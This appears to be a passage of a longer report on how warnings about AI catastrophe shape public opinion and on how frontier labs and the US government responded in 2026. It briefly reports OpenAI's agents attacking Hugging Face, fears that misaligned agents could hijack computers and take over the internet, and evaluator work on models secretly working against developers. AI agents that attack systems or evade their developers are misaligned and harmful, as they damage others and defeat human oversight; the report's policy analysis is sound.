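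The readings did not seem to change how much responsibility participants placed on developers when AI causes harm. This is the experiment's closest test of whether warnings make people blame companies, but it is a loose one. The scenarios involved harms such as a restaurant's chatbot giving wrong information about allergies, and participants who don't blame the restaurant's customers may still think AI companies are careless about catastrophe.

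In the main experiment, half of the 718 participants read articles that described AI in human terms, for example by saying that models "think", and the other half read versions without such language. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference on 12 of 13 outcomes. This suggests that what a text claims about AI matters more than whether it makes AI sound human. A vivid comparison such as the dragon could still have an effect, because it also makes a claim about danger.

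One passage in the catastrophe readings warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Everyone in that group also read the other passages, so the effect of the nuclear comparison can't be separated from theirs. No published experiment appears to have tested such a comparison on its own.

Participants in Hou and colleagues' study took 38 minutes on average to finish the whole task, so the second set of answers records their views just after reading. The effect might fade within days, or it might grow if people read similar warnings every week. The researchers point out that even small shifts could matter across a large population.

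### Arms races and Pandora's box

A message about AI can also stress rivalry between countries. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment by a research group then based at Oxford, which published it in 2019. All the American participants read that analysts thought an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Three groups then read a short news article as well:

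- One quoted a senior security official and argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead.
- One quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- One gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse, and whether it should cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. Only the article quoting Musk clearly changed the answers. It reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%, according to GovAI.

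The article quoting Hawking described the same danger but didn't have this effect, so the result may depend on the messenger or on small differences in wording. It could also be luck, because three messages and two statements make six comparisons. If no message had any effect, six independent tests would still produce at least one result below 0.05 about 26% of the time. Even the control group read about an arms race, so the experiment can't show what happens when someone first describes AI development as a race.

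Participants' answers to the two statements were almost unrelated. Many evidently saw no conflict between investing in military AI and cooperating with China, although those who read the article quoting Musk were more likely to see them as alternatives. GovAI concluded that people who want to warn about the dangers of a race need to explain the trade-off.

Pandora's box, which releases evils into the world in Greek myth, is the most like the dragon of the comparisons tested. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports that people who read a text framing AI as a Pandora's box supported AI less than people who read one about social progress. Because this compares the two texts only with each other, the social progress text may have raised support, the Pandora's box text may have lowered it, or both. Pictures, including images of menacing AI from films, made no difference.

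Reassuring messages can change views on policy too. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) report an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which a positive message about AI's environmental effects made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies. The experiment was about energy and climate, not catastrophe, but the result is a reason to study what companies say about AI's benefits as closely as what they say about its dangers.

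Some professional communicators advise against stressing doom. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm and explaining how people can design AI to serve the public. The institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that the research included 8,255 Americans, some of whom took part in interviews or group discussions rather than experiments. The work's aims include reducing bias and helping marginalised communities, so the same advice may not suit campaigners who want companies to slow frontier development.

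### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls can measure how common an opinion is without showing what caused it. The AP-NORC polling centre interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, after a summer of AI incidents and public warnings. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% chose "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

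Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a law to slow it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

In October a poll of 2,545 adults for ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about several possible consequences of AI's growth. These are the shares who saw a "high risk" of each:

| Possible consequence | "High risk" |
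|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes the poll, and The Pulse of NH, a local news site, has the full report. The order of the poll's results matches Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people think immediate harms are more likely than existential ones. Even so, a third of adults is a large share for a disaster that would kill everyone.

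People rank human control higher when pollsters ask about government priorities. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The two polls are compatible, because a person may think extinction unlikely and still want the government to prevent it, or may take "human control" to mean that a doctor should check an AI system's diagnosis.

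*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) cites a September Politico poll as evidence that most Americans accept that AI could destroy humanity. That majority is compatible with ABC's 33%, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can agree that AI "could" destroy humanity without calling this a high risk.

Two poll questions from 2023 show how a small change in wording might matter. Both concerned the open letter that Musk signed that March, in which the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months. YouGov's question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed, and between 58% and 61% of Americans supported a pause, depending on the framing. When Rethink Priorities repeated the question but wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed, support was 51%, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey How Do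 Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI*.

A large number of experts would plausibly persuade people, but the two organisations used different samples at different times, so the gap of 7 to 10 points is an uncertain measure of the wording's effect. To measure that effect properly, one pollster would have to give the two versions to random halves of the same sample.

Polls about AI competition with China give different impressions depending on whether the question mentions a tradeoff. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 43% of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes a survey with a scale from 0, for unimportant, to 10, for critical to the national interest.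 Neither question asked what people would give up to stay ahead. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that when voters had to choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead.

The autumn polls are better evidence about trust in politicians than about trust in AI companies. In October, 49% of Americans told ABC's pollsters that they trusted neither party to handle AI, about the same share as in April. GovAI (2019) reported that Americans trusted technology firms more than the government to manage AI, but that was almost four years before ChatGPT was released.

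Distrust of companies may also matter less for policy than expected. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulation, while trust in technology firms made no significant difference. People who like regulation may be quicker to see risks, so this doesn't prove that frightening people would increase support for it. In the study's experiment on how to design rules, people in all seven countries preferred safety to innovation.

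Pollsters need to keep asking the same question to see whether warnings change public opinion over time. In *Support for AI Development*, the sociologist Jason Jones (2024) describes an automated poll that does this every day. By 31 May 2026 it had collected answers from 8,551 Americans on 766 days. With about 11 people a day, a one-day jump after a dramatic warning would mean little, but a shift that lasted for months should be visible. But a warning and a real accident often come in the same week, and a poll can't separate their effects.

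### An accusation without a test

No published study appears to have tested how people respond to the accusation that AI companies neglect long-term risks, or to the phrase "tickling the dragon's tail". The accusation combines two claims, that AI is dangerous and that companies are careless, and a reader might accept either one without the other. It might give people who already fear AI someone to blame without adding to their fear, and it might not change the views of people who already distrust all large companies.

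A researcher could separate these effects by giving one group a neutral account of the attack on Hugging Face, a second group the same account with the accusation added, and a third group the account with the dragon comparison. Participants would then divide a fixed sum between fraud prevention and research on loss of control, which would make them choose between the two, whereas ratings would let them score both highly. Repeating the question a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

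Even a large, lasting effect on Prolific participants would be weak evidence about decision-makers. Participants lose nothing by saying in a survey that they want companies to slow down, but an executive who agreed might lose customers to a rival, and a legislator would first hear from the companies' lobbyists.

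## How public warnings reached companies and governments in 2026

Criticism can change what a company does without changing public opinion first. Employees can organise or resign, executives may make promises to protect the company's reputation with recruits and customers, investors can refuse to buy shares, and lawmakers can make those promises legally binding. In the second half of 2026, warnings, accidents, a record stock offering and an election came close together, which makes their effects hard to separate. A company that makes a promise a few days after a warning may have been preparing it for months, and one accident can prompt both the warning and the promise.

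A rough comparison is the appeal of September 2025, in which more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff at three frontier developers, called for international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted that the appeal would do little for governance, largely because of American opposition, and noted that the three companies' chief executives had not signed. A year later, chief executives were publicly agreeing that AI development should slow down. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and models had become far more capable, which may explain the change better than anything the critics wrote.

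### Employees who organised and employees who left

On 28 July 2026 employees of frontier developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary, so someone who wanted development to continue at full speed that summer could still have signed.

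In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, which has 1,134 signatories, 267 of whom withheld their names. By 2 August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) was citing 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and its former superalignment leader, Ilya Sutskever.

OpenAI replied that "at some point in the future" development might speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. At about the same time, Altman said on a podcast that the industry might have to slow down to let society "harden" against new capabilities. He called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the attack only a week before the letter appeared, so the attack explains his change of tone at least as well as the letter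 does.

The departures that drew the most attention came in September. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic early in the month, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. On 11 September Joe Benton, who had left one of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote that humanity might not survive the transition to advanced AI. According to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*, which relays the Associated Press, he wrote that his former colleagues want to do right by the world but feel trapped, because if their company stops, someone less conscientious takes its place, and if it continues, they may help cause enormous harm.

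Pachocki stayed at OpenAI but warned that month that labs could not responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His warning is harder to dismiss as a grievance because he shared responsibility for the work he was criticising.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. He proposed three steps:

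- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access close to an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. The other steps depended on rivals and governments. Amodei also ruled out a halt to training.

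CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) places Amodei's essay after the departures of worried researchers, but Amodei gave different reasons for it. He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

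The staff letter influenced the essay's language, because Amodei used the letter's title as his slogan and linked to its website. But Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already proposed in June, before the September departures, that frontier developers should regularly engage independent evaluators. In September Amodei added deeper access, an immediate commitment and the call to slow down. He also discussed antitrust law, the evaluators' right to publish and several levels of international agreement, according to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик*. A plan that detailed probably took longer to prepare than the few days since Coxon's resignation, though the resignation may have brought its publication forward.

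### What rival executives promised and delivered

Altman answered the same day. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He also promised evaluators the same access. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support.

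Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Musk named no policy. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The releases are compatible with Hassabis's support, since a company can sell finished models while it slows work on the next ones, but they show no sign of restraint.

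Meta's leaders publicly disagreed with calls to slow AI progress. Asianet Newsable's *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress* reports that Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI division, preferred to devote most computing power to serving users rather than to AI that improves itself. Zuckerberg argued that people won't use agents that disobey them, so "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". Wang added that labs in democratic countries face heavy liability for harm. But customers and courts put more pressure on companies over near-term harm than over long-term risks.

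In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes using recruits to advance the "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi suspects that some candidates name the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of what recruits care about. Altman's promise is a clear case of imitation whatever candidates think, because he matched a specific pledge within a day.

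The two companies then kept their promises to different degrees. Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, was awkward because Anthropic pays it directly for the work and has run a joint business group with it since December 2025. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* discusses this alongside an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody doing this job should have other significant business with the lab.

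By mid-October Anthropic had also given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove customer data, privileged legal material and details of how its models are built, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes this as the highest of three levels of access. Organisations at the lowest level need Anthropic's permission to publish.

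That is close to what Amodei had promised. But Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks, which Anthropic had used as its model, have whole teams of resident examiners with rotating staff (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). More evaluators would not remove the limits of testing itself. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to make test results informative about anything outside the tested setting.

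OpenAI took longer and gave less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside organisations, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, examines in detail:

- Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether its models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed.
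- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unflattering. But the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal chat, and none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Amodei had named that check as a main purpose of embedding evaluators. OpenAI said the agreements met its commitments under a later White House accord, which are looser than Altman's September pledge. It did not mention the pledge.

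By October OpenAI had also fired three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. CNBC reported that OpenAI disputed his account. Whoever is right, the dismissals could make other employees reluctant to help evaluators, who depend on staff to tell them where to look.

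### Investors

When Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic had already confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a stock offering. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was then ahead of OpenAI commercially, had made a profit for two quarters running and was claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. If all the companies in a race slow down together, their order tends to stay the same, which benefits the leader. One advantage Amodei himself saw in coordinated pacing was that it would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

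At the listing on 19 November, he said Anthropic would keep its safety principles under commercial and political pressure, according to Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026). Eleven days later he announced the delay in training Anthropic's next model, an early test of that promise. He also said the company had paused general releases of new frontier models.

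The shares had dipped below their offer price of $83 the week before. On the morning of the announcement they were up about 8%, at $98.85, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* in The Straits Times. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but there was no sign that the delay put investors off.

The delay counts against the simplest version of the marketing theory, that the September essay was only an advertisement for the offering. If it had been, Anthropic would have had less reason to accept a costly delay once it had the money. But a listed company still cares about its share price and image, and there is no sign here that investors demanded more caution. They tolerated restraint from a company whose revenue was growing fast, and might be less patient with one that was falling behind.

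### Trump, China and the White House Accord

The employees had asked Washington for help, and Amodei wanted the government to make some forms of cooperation between rivals legal. Trump rejected a slowdown, and his former AI adviser David Sacks said companies should control their own risks. China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep American dominance, according to Alberto. The newspaper had some grounds for this accusation, because Amodei also supported tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China.

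On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms at length. Each company promised four layers of control:

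- Monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, with controls to stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure someone fixes any problem.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

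The signatories also agreed to meet to set common safety standards, and acknowledged that turning the steps into law might later make sense. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord created no new law, common auditor or standard method of testing. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up his terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The point of Amodei's essay was to limit how fast companies may develop AI, and nothing in the four layers does that.

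The accord's text reflects several causes. Its promise about hacking clearly responds to incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The outside auditor resembles the evaluators Amodei had proposed 17 days earlier, although a company can comply while giving its auditor far less access. The companies also had a defensive reason to sign. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation of the industry, and voluntary controls gave Trump something to praise instead of regulation. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he told reporters, according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

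The administration chose a voluntary text even though it had the power to give AI companies orders. It was willing to use that power, but not to make them slow down. In June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns it did not define (CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

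One result was a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House established around Xi Jinping's state visit in September. This went a little way towards Amodei's international step, but a hotline helps after something has gone wrong and does not commit either country to a slower pace.

### From promises to limits in November

Democrats made large gains in the November midterm elections, and some lawmakers began to discuss a Senate committee on AI policy, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Voters had many reasons to choose Democrats, so the result does not show that they were responding to the warnings. But it made new rules for AI companies more likely, which gave the companies a reason to propose rules they could accept.

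On 22 November Pachocki published his proposal for common limits on development. He suggested perplexity as one measure, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and one that gave it one in two would have 2, so lower is better. Pachocki expected AI to contribute fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, perhaps before monitoring had caught up (Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*).

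He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply, so no company could yet keep or break it. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman backed the idea and connected it to the signatories' promise to set common standards. OpenAI then published the perplexity of its own models over time, giving rivals and researchers something to check. This was the only part of the proposal that OpenAI had carried out.

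Wang published a warning a few hours after Pachocki did. He wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that avoiding one would probably require the industry to depart from its "default path" (TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the post). He proposed no specific changes. When readers objected that he was racing to build superintelligence, he cited Meta's delay of its Muse model, its part in the accord and Zuckerberg's policy on computing power. Wang's language was more alarmed than before, but he made no new commitment. Zuckerberg had already cited the delay and the computing policy in September.

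Progress in AI explains Alexandr Wang's alarm better than outside criticism does. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude had recently proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem. Wang, who grew up in Los Alamos, wrote that many physicists would call the atomic bomb "a homework problem" by comparison. He used Los Alamos to show how capable AI had become, and drew no lesson from the laboratory's accidents.

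In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its successors, and broader pacing. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself and exempted safety work.

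If each generation of models took 90 days to build with help from the one before, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 16%, and a 90-day wait would double it. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused the training delay. During the delay, the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. Staff warnings may have contributed to the delay, but so could the company's earlier accidents, METR's finding about the faster progress of the company's models, and the prospect of legislation.

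Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He argued that Amodei had thought hard about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would control it, and that established companies would write the rules. But Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they obey the law. A company seeking protection from rivals and lawsuits would ask for the opposite, so these parts of the plan count against Le Pogam's suspicion.

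A more practical worry is that companies would learn to meet only the paperwork requirements. Thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept a separate one as its own policy.

| Promise | When | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: evaluators with employee-like access | 12 September | Six METR researchers were at work and could publish without a veto |
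| OpenAI: the same access | 12 September | OpenAI had signed four short agreements with much narrower access |
| Six companies: four layers of control | 29 September | Anthropic and OpenAI had engaged outside evaluators, but no law required it |
| OpenAI: common limits on development | 22 November | OpenAI had published its perplexity data, but nobody had set a limit |
| Anthropic: a wait before new models help build others | 30 November | Anthropic had set a 14-day rule for itself, while the 60 to 90 days remained a proposal to Congress |

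### When warnings help the race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict between countries. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a change in expectations is enough to change the outcome at intermediate levels of risk, which shows how this could happen.

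Suppose two labs each gain 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 2 and the other gains nothing. A lab that thinks there is a 60% chance its rival will hold back expects 1.8 from holding back and 1.6 from racing, so it holds back. If a speech about an unstoppable race lowers that estimate to 40%, the figures become 1.2 and 1.4, and the lab races even though the technology and the danger haven't changed. The effect disappears when the risk is so low that a lab would race whatever its rival did.

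Benton's former colleagues reasoned in roughly this way. Amodei uses a version of the argument when he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Trump's case against slowing down also starts from the fear that China will win. A warning that AI is immensely powerful can support that case as easily as the case for a slowdown, because a government that believes the warning may become more determined to build it first.

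Khlaaf and Myers West extend the criticism to military AI in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They argue that AI companies and safety organisations have used a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks to justify weaker safety standards than engineers apply to other dangerous systems. Even while Anthropic was warning about AI-assisted hacking, it had reportedly placed about half a dozen engineers at the US National Security Agency to support offensive cyber operations, according to CFR.

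Critics can still discuss competitive pressure without calling it irresistible. Wang did so in November when he attacked the "lazy" belief that superintelligence is inevitable. Pachocki's proposal could make each lab think the others are more likely to hold back, if the labs believe him. An offer that nobody can verify will not change their estimates much, which is one reason Amodei put evaluators first in his plan.

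Warnings can also become associated with one party. After the midterms, Bloomberg expected the incoming Democratic Congress to clash with Trump over AI rules. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a warning that persuades only Democrats is unlikely to lead to federal law while Trump is in office. The public was less divided, with majorities of both parties telling pollsters in September that AI was moving too fast. The Western Journal, a conservative site, presented the accord as protection from AI "going rogue" without heavy regulation, which suggests its readers could oppose the rules without dismissing the danger.

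Saying less would avoid some of these effects, but it would also leave the public relying on the companies' own accounts of themselves. Without Altman's public pledge, there would be no standard for judging OpenAI's agreements with evaluators. Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI fired, said that during his last week the company was still bargaining with outside auditors over small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all when Altman had already promised the access, and that nobody had a good answer.
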